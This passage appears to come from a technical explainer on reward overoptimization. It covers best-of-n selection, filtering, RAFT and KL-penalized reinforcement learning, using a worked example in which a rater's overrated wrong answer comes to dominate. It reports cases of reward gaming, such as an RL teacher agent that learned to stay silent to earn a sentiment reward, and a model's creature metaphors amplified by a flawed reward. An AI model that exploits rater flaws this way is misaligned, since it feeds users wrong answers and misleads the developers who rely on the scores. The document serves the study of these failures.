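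The rarer the overrated answer is, the larger n must be before best-of-n often selects it. If it makes up 1% of the reference policy's answers, best-of-n selects it about half the time when n is 69. If it makes up only one in ten thousand, reaching that rate takes about 6,900 draws.

Developers can also train a model on the winners. *RAFT* (2023) fine-tunes a model on its highest-scoring outputs and repeats the process, which the paper describes as learning from a series of best-of-K policies. If each round's training copies the winners exactly, the best of K draws from a best-of-K policy has the same distribution as the best of K² draws from the original model. Two rounds with K = 10 are therefore equivalent to best-of-100, and the example's error rate reaches 63% although no round compared more than ten answers. Yi and colleagues cite a related result by Ferbach and others, in which repeated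 curation by a reward function leaves only the outputs with the highest reward, all of which are wrong in the example.

*RAFT* points out that training in separate rounds lets developers inspect the selected data and notice when a model is exploiting flaws in the reward model. This should help with crude exploits. It would help less with a confident false claim backed by a plausible reference, because developers might believe the claim too.

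### Why a pass mark and a ranking give different results

Filtering and best-of-100 use the same rater, scores and reference policy, and Iyengar's exact formulas explain the gap in their accuracy. Filtering picks at random among accepted answers, so its accuracy is the average for all answers above the pass mark. Best-of-n picks the top scorer, so its accuracy approaches that of the answers at the very top of the score range as n grows. In the example, 89 of every 90 answers above the pass mark are sound, but none of those at the very top are.

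Filtering keeps the error rate low in this example because the pass mark treats scores of 0.8 and 1.0 alike, so the overrated answer gains nothing from its higher score. If the rater could only give a pass or a fail, best-of-n would behave like the filter, and its error rate would settle at 1.1% as n grew. The low error rate also depends on a lenient pass mark. If developers raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, only overrated answers would pass and the filtered model would always be wrong.

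A fine-grained score works better than an accept-or-reject verdict when the top-scoring answers are more reliable than the average accepted answer. Iyengar tested a score that combines the verdicts of many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, submitting the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when relying on a single judge's approval. A developer can test both methods on a sample of questions with known answers to see which suits a task.

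### How the loss grows with n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how much best-of-n can lose to a better policy when the reward model is imperfect. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true score over the reference policy's answers. They also use a coverage coefficient C, which is large if the better policy relies on answers the reference policy seldom gives. Once n is large enough relative to C, and up to constant factors, the shortfall in true score is at most

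R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

where R is the highest possible score.

The term with C/n is the risk of never drawing a good answer, which shrinks with more draws. The term √(n·ε²) is the harm from scoring errors. As derived above, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can raise the average squared error at most n-fold, from ε² to n·ε². The square root converts this back into units of score.

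If a wrong answer in the numerical example is truly worth 0.2, the reward model is off by 0.8 on 1% of answers and exact on the rest, so ε² is 0.0064 and ε is 0.08. Under the bound, scoring errors could inflate the average score by up to 0.8 at n = 100. The actual inflation is 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The best n is so small because good answers are easy to find here, since a policy that gave only sound answers would have a C of about 1.1.

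With the best choice of n, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring C and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate in general, although other methods can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error to an eighth would cut the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter for best-of-n and to an eighth for an optimal method.

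The proof that the harm can grow like √(n·ε²) uses a case with a mediocre answer, a good one and a rare bad one. The reference policy gives the bad answer with probability 1/(2n), and the reward model gives it the top score. With n = 100 and ε = 0.08, the bad answer appears 0.5% of the time and has a true score of 0.2, while the good answer's is 1. At least one bad answer turns up in 39% of batches of 100, and best-of-n returns it every time. Because the bad answer is so rare, the reward model's average error stays within the limit. The bad answer is made rarer as n grows, so the construction describes the worst case for each n and does not predict what will happen on any single task.

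For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per problem from each of several small language models and selected among them with four reward models. With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. At n = 8,192, accuracy was lower than that of a single random answer by a relative 12% for Mistral-7B, 6% for Phi-3-Mini and 4% for Llama-3-3B. With the largest reward model, the same n raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 64%. A large n therefore reduces accuracy only with some reward models, but a developer may not know in advance which ones. The team proposes a more cautious selection rule that avoids most of the decline.

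### Judging best-of-n by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute part of this conclusion. They argue that an average numerical score may mean little when true quality is known only through comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten would leave best-of-n's choices the same but increase the squared error a hundredfold. They instead judge a policy by its *win rate*, which is how often its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the reference policy's answers.

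By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other way of selecting from the same draws can guarantee a much better result. This may help explain why this simple method does well in practice. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-n performed about as well as their own algorithm. They attribute this to the tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. In their theory, best-of-n is also close to optimal in this case.

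Using win rate changes the conclusion because it ignores how much better one answer is than another. In the construction above, suppose the reference policy gives the good answer 10% of the time and the mediocre one 89.5% of the time. Returning the bad answer instead of the good one lowers the true score from 1 to 0.2. But the bad answer still beats the mediocre one, which has a true score of 0 and makes up most of the reference policy's output. The bad answer's win rate is therefore about 90%, compared with 95% for the good answer.

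That reassurance does not apply to the running example, because its overrated answer is wrong while most of the reference policy's answers are sound. At n = 100, best-of-n has a true win rate of about 24%, but its win rate would be 83% if measured by the rater's own scores. Beirami and colleagues show that a win rate measured with the same scores used for selection can be at most n/(n + 1). A developer who saw a figure near that limit would learn that the selection was working as intended, but not whether the scores were right.

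Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n does harm, and their bound on the loss contains a term proportional to n times the misordering rate. They propose drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score. With enough draws, this is the filtered model again, with a pass mark that only 1/M of the reference policy's answers meet. However many answers the developer draws, none becomes more than about M times as likely as under the reference policy. In the example, the error rate stays at 2% for M = 2 and 10% for M = 10. The developer still has to choose M, and at M = 100 every answer returned would be wrong.

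## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the model that generates the next answers. If training maximizes only the average score, the best possible policy always gives the top-scoring answer. In the running example, that answer is the overrated one, so the error rate is 100%.

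Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome *distribution collapse*. Better search would not prevent it, because the objective favors it. They consider it undesirable even when the top-scoring answer is the best one, partly because a model that spreads its probability across answers can show how uncertain it is. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, replied that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly. This disagreement matters less when the top-scoring answer is wrong, because a collapsed model gives that answer every time instead of occasionally.

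### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, training looks for the policy q that maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the score of answer y and π_ref is the reference policy. To find the best q, define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

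J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when q equals π*, so the optimum is π*. The divergence in this formula is a reverse KL, which leads to mode seeking if the model cannot represent π* exactly.

At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, shifting some probability toward it would raise J. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this condition to test whether a policy is optimal. In the example with β = 0.1, the value is 0.796 for all three kinds of answer. The overrated answer has the highest score but also the largest penalty, because it has become nearly eight times as common.

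The table applies the formula to the example.

| β | Recognized errors | Overrated answers | Total error | Average score from the rater | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 1% | 11% | 0.742 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 0.768 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 0.803 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.815 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 38% | 38% | 0.876 | 1.16 |
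| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.999 | 4.56 |

As with best-of-n, mild optimization lowers the error rate and strong optimization raises it, while the rater's average score rises throughout. The error rate is lowest, at about 3.4%, when β ≈ 0.24. Best-of-n would need about 48 draws to match the error rate at β = 0.05, and about 550 to match the one at β = 0.02.

These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The example also depends on the rater giving graded scores. Dymetman proves that if ratings are only pass or fail, π* approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero, so the example's error rate would settle at the filter's 1.1%.

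### Reading the score as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence that answer y is good, and π* is the posterior, the distribution of answers given that they are good. On this view, the penalty brings the prior into the calculation, in addition to keeping training stable.

The Bayesian interpretation requires r(y) to be the logarithm of a probability, so it can never exceed zero. In the paper's appendix, β is 1 and exp(r(y)) is the probability that the answer is good. Suppose the rater's scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 were probabilities that the answers are good. A Bayesian would multiply each answer's share by its score and rescale, which gives 96.0% sound answers, 2.7% recognized errors and 1.3% overrated answers. This raises the ratio of overrated to sound answers by a factor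 of only 1.25, because sound answers already score 0.8 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

Using the logarithms of these probabilities as scores and lowering β to 1/k would increase that factor to 1.25^k. This would be the right update if k raters had judged the answer independently and all approved, but with one rater it counts the same opinion k times. At k ≈ 20, the overrated answer would be as common as the sound one.

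Reward models trained on comparisons don't produce log-probabilities of this kind. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a correction. It defines an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and replaces the raw score r with ln σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reference answer's score. Raising r from r₀ − 2 to r₀ adds 1.43 to the transformed score, while raising it from r₀ + 2 to r₀ + 4 adds only 0.11, although both changes add 2 to the raw score. The correction limits how much an answer can gain by being rated as superb instead of good.

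Even a properly scaled score is evidence only of what the rater thinks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can condition a predictive model on observations but not directly on facts about the world.

### When the overrated answer takes over

The formula for π* also shows when an overrated answer overtakes a sound one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio of two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

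ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Setting the left side to zero gives the β at which a and b are equally likely:

β = (r(a) − r(b)) / (ln π_ref(b) − ln π_ref(a)).

For the overrated and sound answers in the example, this is 0.2/(ln 0.89 − ln 0.01) = 0.2/4.49, or about 0.045. The overrated answer's share changes abruptly around this point, from 7.7% at β = 0.1 to about 90% at β = 0.03.

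GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two high-scoring regions. One region scored 0.75, and the other scored 1.0 but was less common under the reference policy. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.132, and the simulated policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

They also describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, one that scores 0.1 higher becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. The example's overrated answer would prevail even if its reference probability were 10^−80. Sampling during training would never produce such an answer, so the optimum here poorly predicts what a real run would do.

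### The price of a rare mistake

The KL penalty for making a rare mistake common is small because it depends on the logarithm of the mistake's probability. Suppose a mistake has probability ε under the reference policy, and the new policy makes it every time. The divergence is then ln(1/ε), by the same calculation as for the filtered model. That is 4.6 nats for a mistake made once in a hundred answers and 13.8 nats for one made once in a million, so a mistake ten thousand times rarer produces only three times the divergence.

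The next table varies the overrated answer's reference probability while keeping the sound answers at about 89%.

| Reference probability of the overrated answer | Cost of always giving it (nats) | β at which it is as likely as a sound answer | Draws for best-of-n to return it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.045 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.022 | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.015 | about 693,000 |

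Reaching a mistake ten thousand times rarer takes ten thousand times as many draws in best-of-n, but in the penalized optimum it takes a β one-third as large. Chi-squared divergence increases with rarity, roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes penalizing it to control overoptimization.

A large enough β keeps rare mistakes rare. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound for cases where only a rare set of outputs, with total reference probability p, earns any reward. The optimal policy then moves at most (exp(R/β) − 1)p of the reference policy's probability to different outputs, where R is the maximum reward. If p is one in a million and R = 1, the bound is about 0.015% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.05 the bound no longer restricts anything, and the optimal policy produces the rare outputs 99.8% of the time.

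Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that a drastic change in behavior can require very little divergence. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, using the language model Mixtral to generate the student's replies. Another model scored how positive those replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-scoring strategy. The team therefore capped the total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

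With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used a good part of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added little, because Mixtral gives a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the teacher played by the original model over the one played by the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

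If the reference policy does something in one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations, a policy within 10 nats of it can do that thing in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The model assigned this behavior a higher probability than it has among people, as one would expect of a clone that hedges against the unfamiliar. The penalty measures departure from the clone, so it can stay small while the policy does things no demonstrator would do. A finite divergence rules out anything to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, but language models rarely assign exactly zero.

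### What training has to find

A training run can reinforce only the answers it samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that an event of probability μ appears about once in 1/μ samples. A batch of 500 answers has less than a 1% chance of missing a mistake that occurs once in a hundred answers, but a 99.95% chance of missing one that occurs once in a million.

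Rare answers also spread slowly at first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that maximizes the average score with exact updates. The strength of each answer's update is its probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. At the start of training in the example, this is 0.01 × 0.258, or 0.003, for the overrated answer and 0.89 × 0.058, or 0.052, for the sound one. The sound answer becomes more likely, and the overrated answer becomes less likely for a time.

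Once the recognized errors are nearly gone, the average score is close to 0.8 and the sound answer has almost no advantage left. The overrated answer then begins to spread, and it spreads faster as it becomes more common. If the overrated answer is a hundred times rarer at the start of this phase, it needs roughly a hundred times as long to take over. A run that stops early may therefore remove the errors the rater recognizes before the overrated answers spread.

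Training can reach much rarer answers than best-of-n can if the scores improve along the way. Suppose an overrated answer takes three changes to reach, such as a more confident tone, then a more specific claim, then a convincing but irrelevant reference. Each change raises the score and has a 1% chance of appearing once the previous one is present. The reference policy therefore makes all three changes in only one answer per million, and best-of-n would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding one. Training can make the first change common before the second appears, and the second common before the third, so each change only has to turn up at a rate of 1%.

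*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves related results for simplified language models. If each complete answer receives one pass-or-fail score, the number of scored answers needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability of the rewarded answer before training. If the model initially does no better than guessing, this number grows exponentially with the answer's length. For ten steps with ten options each, it is on the order of 10^10. Scoring every step reduces that factor to roughly 10 × 10. In the paper's experiments, answers that started with almost no probability stayed there when only the final result was scored, but became more likely when every step was scored. The paper is about finding correct answers, but a learner finds overrated ones in the same way.

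In practice, reinforcement learning seems mostly to amplify what a model already does fairly often. The practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) cites several studies with the same pattern. Such training can easily amplify a mistake found in 1% of answers, but probably not one found in a billionth of answers, unless scores rise as answers get closer to it.

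OpenAI's models showed a harmless example of an overrated feature becoming common when they began mentioning goblins and other creatures unusually often. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in that training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions of goblins increased again in GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality but had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

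### Why a run may end somewhere else

As derived above, a policy q falls short of the best achievable J by β KL(q‖π*). Very different policies can have similar shortfalls. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy π* is wrong 38% of the time. A policy that gave only sound answers would fall short by 0.024, and one that gave only overrated answers by 0.048. A run that never discovered the overrated answer would therefore score only slightly below the optimum on the training objective, and its users would be better off.

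Programming mistakes can also change which policy the training moves toward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined the common practice of estimating the divergence from sampled answers and letting software differentiate the estimate. This omits part of the gradient, because changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. For the simplest estimate, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty does nothing. A popular alternative produces the gradient of KL(π_ref‖q), which has the two policies in the wrong order.

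The reversed penalty has a different optimal policy, βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.2, this policy's error rate is about 17%, compared with 3.5% for the intended penalty. Tang and Munos confirmed in small simulations that the faulty version converges to this policy. The correct version came closer to π* as they used more samples per update. For long answers, many programs apply the penalty one word at a time and ignore how each word affects later ones, so the resulting policy may match neither formula.

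## What mode seeking does to rare mistakes

The formula for π* gives the best policy for a model that can represent any distribution over answers. A model that cannot represent π* has to get part of it wrong, and reverse KL affects which part. *Mode seeking* is the tendency of such a model to settle on one high-probability region of the target, called a *mode*, and drop the others. The model therefore stops making a rare mistake if sound answers are the largest mode, but makes the mistake every time if it has become the largest mode.

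### Two uses of reverse KL

Reverse KL appears in RLHF in two places. The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), compares the trained policy π with the reference policy. Maximizing the whole objective, score and penalty together, is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), where π* is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated scores. People call both mode seeking, but π_ref and π* can have different main modes. The main mode of π_ref is what the demonstrator usually writes, which in the running example is a sound answer. The main mode of π* is a sound answer only when β is above about 0.045.

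Mode seeking is often considered safe in imitation learning. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) prefers reverse KL because the learner may lose some of the expert's variety but will avoid behavior very different from the demonstrations. That argument requires the target to be the expert's own behavior. When the target is π*, the learner instead avoids whatever has low probability after reweighting by the rater's scores.

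### What each divergence penalizes

Both divergences average the logarithm of a probability ratio, but they take the weights from different distributions:

reverse KL = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π*(y) )

forward KL = Σ π*(y) ln( π*(y) / π(y) )

Reverse KL weights each answer by the policy's probability of giving it. As *TMPO* (2026) points out, an answer the policy never gives contributes zero, however common it is in the target. Forward KL weights each answer by its probability in the target, so the divergence is infinite if the policy never gives an answer that the target includes.

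At β = 0.1, the target in the example is about 92.3% sound answers and 7.7% overrated ones, ignoring the 0.03% that are recognized errors. The table shows the penalty, in nats, for giving the overrated answer less often than the target does.

| How often the policy gives the overrated answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.0001% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
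| Never | 0.08 | Infinite |

Under reverse KL, dropping the answer altogether costs only 0.08 nats, which is −ln 0.923.

Reverse KL is instead the larger of the two when a policy gives answers that the target almost excludes. Suppose a policy makes recognized errors 10% of the time and otherwise follows the target's proportions. The reverse KL is 0.50 nats and the forward KL is 0.10. If the target gave recognized errors a million times less probability, the reverse KL would rise to 1.9 while the forward KL would stay near 0.1. A clone trained by forward KL can therefore leave some probability on words no person would write.

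*TMPO* also guarantees that if the forward KL divergence is D, no mode's share can fall short of its target by more than √(D/2). Reverse KL provides the same guarantee, because the bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds whichever distribution comes first. The bound is also too loose to protect rare answers. D would have to be below 0.0002 to ensure that an answer with a 1% target share keeps any probability.

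### A policy with room for one kind of answer

The extreme case is a policy that can give only one kind of answer. If it always gives answer a, the sum in the reverse KL has one term:

KL(π‖π*) = 1 × ln( 1 / π*(a) ) = −ln π*(a).

The best such policy therefore picks whichever kind of answer has the largest share of the target.

| β | Overrated answer's share of the target | Cost of always giving a sound answer (nats) | Cost of always giving the overrated answer (nats) | Error rate of the one-answer policy |
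|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 0.08 | 2.57 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.04 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 5.5 | 0.004 | 100% |

At β = 0.1, mode seeking improves on the target, because the policy drops both kinds of error. At β = 0.04, it is worse than the target, which still gives sound answers 38% of the time. A developer who lowered β gradually would see only sound answers until β reached about 0.045, and only errors after that. The developer would get no warning from the rater's scores, because they would jump from 0.8 to 1.0 at the same point.

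The penalty alone would never cause this switch, because it favors a sound answer at every β. Always giving the overrated answer produces a divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.12 for always giving a sound one. At β = 0.04, however, the extra divergence lowers the objective by only 0.18, less than the 0.2 that the overrated answer gains in score.

### When the model can represent the target

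A language model is far more flexible than a one-answer policy. GX-Chen and colleagues compared an inflexible and a flexible case by fitting simple distributions to a target with several modes. A bell curve showed the textbook pattern. It fit one mode under reverse KL and spread across the modes under forward KL. A distribution with a separate probability for every outcome matched the target closely under either divergence. When an exact match is possible, both divergences have the same optimum because both reach their minimum of zero at that match.

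Even a single bell curve fitted by reverse KL does not always concentrate on one mode. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fitted one to a mixture of two bell curves, and it covered both, including the low-probability valley between them. Reverse KL contains a term that favors spread-out distributions, and this term can outweigh the penalty for placing probability in the valley. When the weight on that term was reduced, the fitted curve concentrated on one of the two.

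GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that when RLHF concentrates on a few answers, the target is usually the reason. The target's shape depends on β, the differences in score and the reference probabilities. The ratio of about 10^43 given earlier, for a score gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, is a property of the target, so a model flexible enough to match the target exactly would lose its variety even without mode seeking. In the later version of their abstract, they qualify this conclusion by noting that the type of penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

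Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about *strategies*, which they define as groups of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. If the gap between the scores of the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This holds whether the penalty is a KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

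Equal scores do not guarantee variety either. Under the optimal policy, two answers with the same score keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. The optimal policy would also have favored 1, but it would have kept both numbers in their original proportions, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

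### Reversing the penalty

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found evidence that a reverse KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), can let a policy drop some of the reference policy's modes. They trained a mathematics model until its accuracy on held-out problems peaked, then continued training with that version as the reference. Penalty weights (β) up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in accuracy, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped improvement. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), but KL(π_ref‖π) fell much less, which suggests that the model was still losing some of its earlier solutions. Adding one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training answers prevented the decline.

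*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) changes the penalty itself. It applies a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty on problems where the model should retain its abilities, and lets the model explore freely on others. Dymetman, who discusses this work, reports that it improved both first-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one when training a small model on mathematics. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the forward penalty kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful.

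A forward penalty does not make the whole objective a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, its gradient does not match that of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum is the distribution already derived for the faulty penalty code that Tang and Munos examined. In the example, it gives these results:

| β | Overrated answers, reverse penalty | Overrated answers, forward penalty | Sound answers, reverse penalty | Sound answers, forward penalty |
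|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 14% | 97% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 55% | 92% | 44% |
| 0.04 | 62% | 82% | 38% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 91% | 0.4% | 9% |

The forward penalty preserves more sound answers when β is very small, but at larger values it lets the overrated answer become much more common. It weights each answer by its reference probability, and making a 1% answer 55 times as common doesn't in itself increase the penalty. The penalty rises only because sound answers become rarer, and halving their share adds about 0.62 nats. Under the reverse penalty, the overrated answer's increase alone would add 2.2 nats. The table shows that a penalty can preserve the reference policy's main answers while doing little to keep its rare mistakes rare. It doesn't show that either penalty is safer, because the two aren't equally strong at the same β.

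### Collapse with approve-or-reject ratings

When every answer either passes or fails, π* approaches the filtered model as β falls, and the filtered model keeps all the variety among approved answers. Dymetman argues that training can still collapse, because a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Matching it exactly could require the model to compute, at each word, how likely every possible continuation is to pass, which is much harder than memorizing one approved answer.

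As β shrinks, even a small advantage in approval rate outweighs any difference in divergence from the reference policy. A model that can't match the filtered model may therefore do best with a narrow policy whose outputs nearly always pass. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction because the result depends on what the model can represent.

A toy experiment illustrates mode seeking. The outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The model generates each symbol from only the one before it, so it cannot compare the last symbol with the first. The reference policy passes about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating its previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Fitting the same kind of model to the filtered model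 by forward KL preserved far more variety, but only 39% of the fitted model's outputs passed.

The model could represent a better policy than always writing 000, but training failed to find it. That policy varies its first symbol and then repeats it twice. It always passes, as 000 does, but diverges less from the reference, so its objective is higher at every β. Dymetman observed a similar failure with a model that could represent the filtered model. Training collapsed at small β when it started from the reference policy, but much less when it started from a solution for a moderate β.

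The effect of mode seeking on scoring errors depends on which approved answer survives. In the running example, the filtered model gives the overrated answer 1.1% of the time, so a policy that can give only one kind of answer would drop it. But if the policy can give only one exact sentence, the result depends on how probable each wording is, as it does in low-temperature sampling. Suppose the sound answers have 178 equally common wordings, each with a 0.5% share of the reference policy, while the overrated answer always has the same wording and a 1% share. The overrated sentence is then the most probable approved output, and a one-sentence policy would always give it. An approve-or-reject rating removes the overrated answer's advantage in score, but not the advantage it gets from having all its probability on one wording.

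### Experiments with other divergences

Forward KL can target the filtered model directly because it stays finite even if the policy occasionally gives a rejected answer. Almost any language model does so, and reverse KL to the filtered model is then infinite. Cloning approved answers minimizes this forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues accordingly interpret *STaR* and *RAFT* as methods that build a target from high-scoring outputs and then fit it by forward KL.

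In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tested a range of divergences, set by a parameter α, from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, using the filtered model as the target. For comparison, they trained models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

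On 200 held-out problems, values of α near 1 gave first-attempt accuracy comparable to standard reinforcement learning. With α = 0.25, the model was less accurate on the first attempt but solved the most problems at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO without a KL penalty was much more accurate than the original model on the first attempt, but the original solved more problems once each had 16 attempts. GRPO had made many problems easier and others unsolvable within the available attempts. On one problem the team examined, it produced the same proof 16 times in a row.

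Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence for this loss of variety, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues mainly blame the target. The disagreement comes partly from the kind of score. A Lean checker only passes or fails a proof, so the filtered model includes every valid proof the original model could write. A narrow result must then come from the fitting or the training process. With graded scores and a small β, the target itself is narrow. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy a limited model can reach or because it changes the course of training, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

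In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added a matching term to GRPO. It trains the model so that its relative probabilities for each group of sampled answers match a target proportional to the answers' exponentiated scores. On difficult optimization problems such as route planning, average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. They describe the method as an approximation to forward KL, but their loss is a squared difference, which stays finite even when the model drops an answer. The answers are also sampled from the current model, so the term cannot bring back an answer the model no longer gives. The experiment is therefore better evidence for maintaining variety than for forward KL specifically.

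### Variety and overrated answers

These experiments mostly use automatic checks or exact measures of quality, where a rare high-scoring answer is usually a valuable discovery. But a fallible rater can give the same high score to a rare mistake. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states that when the scoring model gives the worse of two equally common outputs a higher score, the optimal policy produces that output more often.

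*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between optimizing estimated scores and optimizing true ones depends on 1/β and on the mean squared error of the estimates. But the analysis assumes that scoring errors average out to zero, so it does not cover a rater who overrates the same answer every time.

Methods that promote rare high-scoring answers can make such a rater's mistakes more common. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving extra reward to answers that score above a threshold but are unlikely under the reference model, so that all answers above the threshold become equally likely in the target distribution. In a test on chat prompts, this method produced answers that were more varied than GRPO's by most measures and that scored higher on a second reward model.

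In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5 and each kind of answer treated as one answer, the method gives the overrated answer a 50% share at any β. Filtering at the same threshold would leave it at 1.1%. The result again depends on how many wordings each kind of answer has, because the method equalizes individual answers. If the sound answers have 89 wordings and the overrated answer has one, the overrated share is 1.1%. If the overrated answer has 100 wordings instead, its share is 53%, even though those wordings together made up 1% of the reference policy's output.

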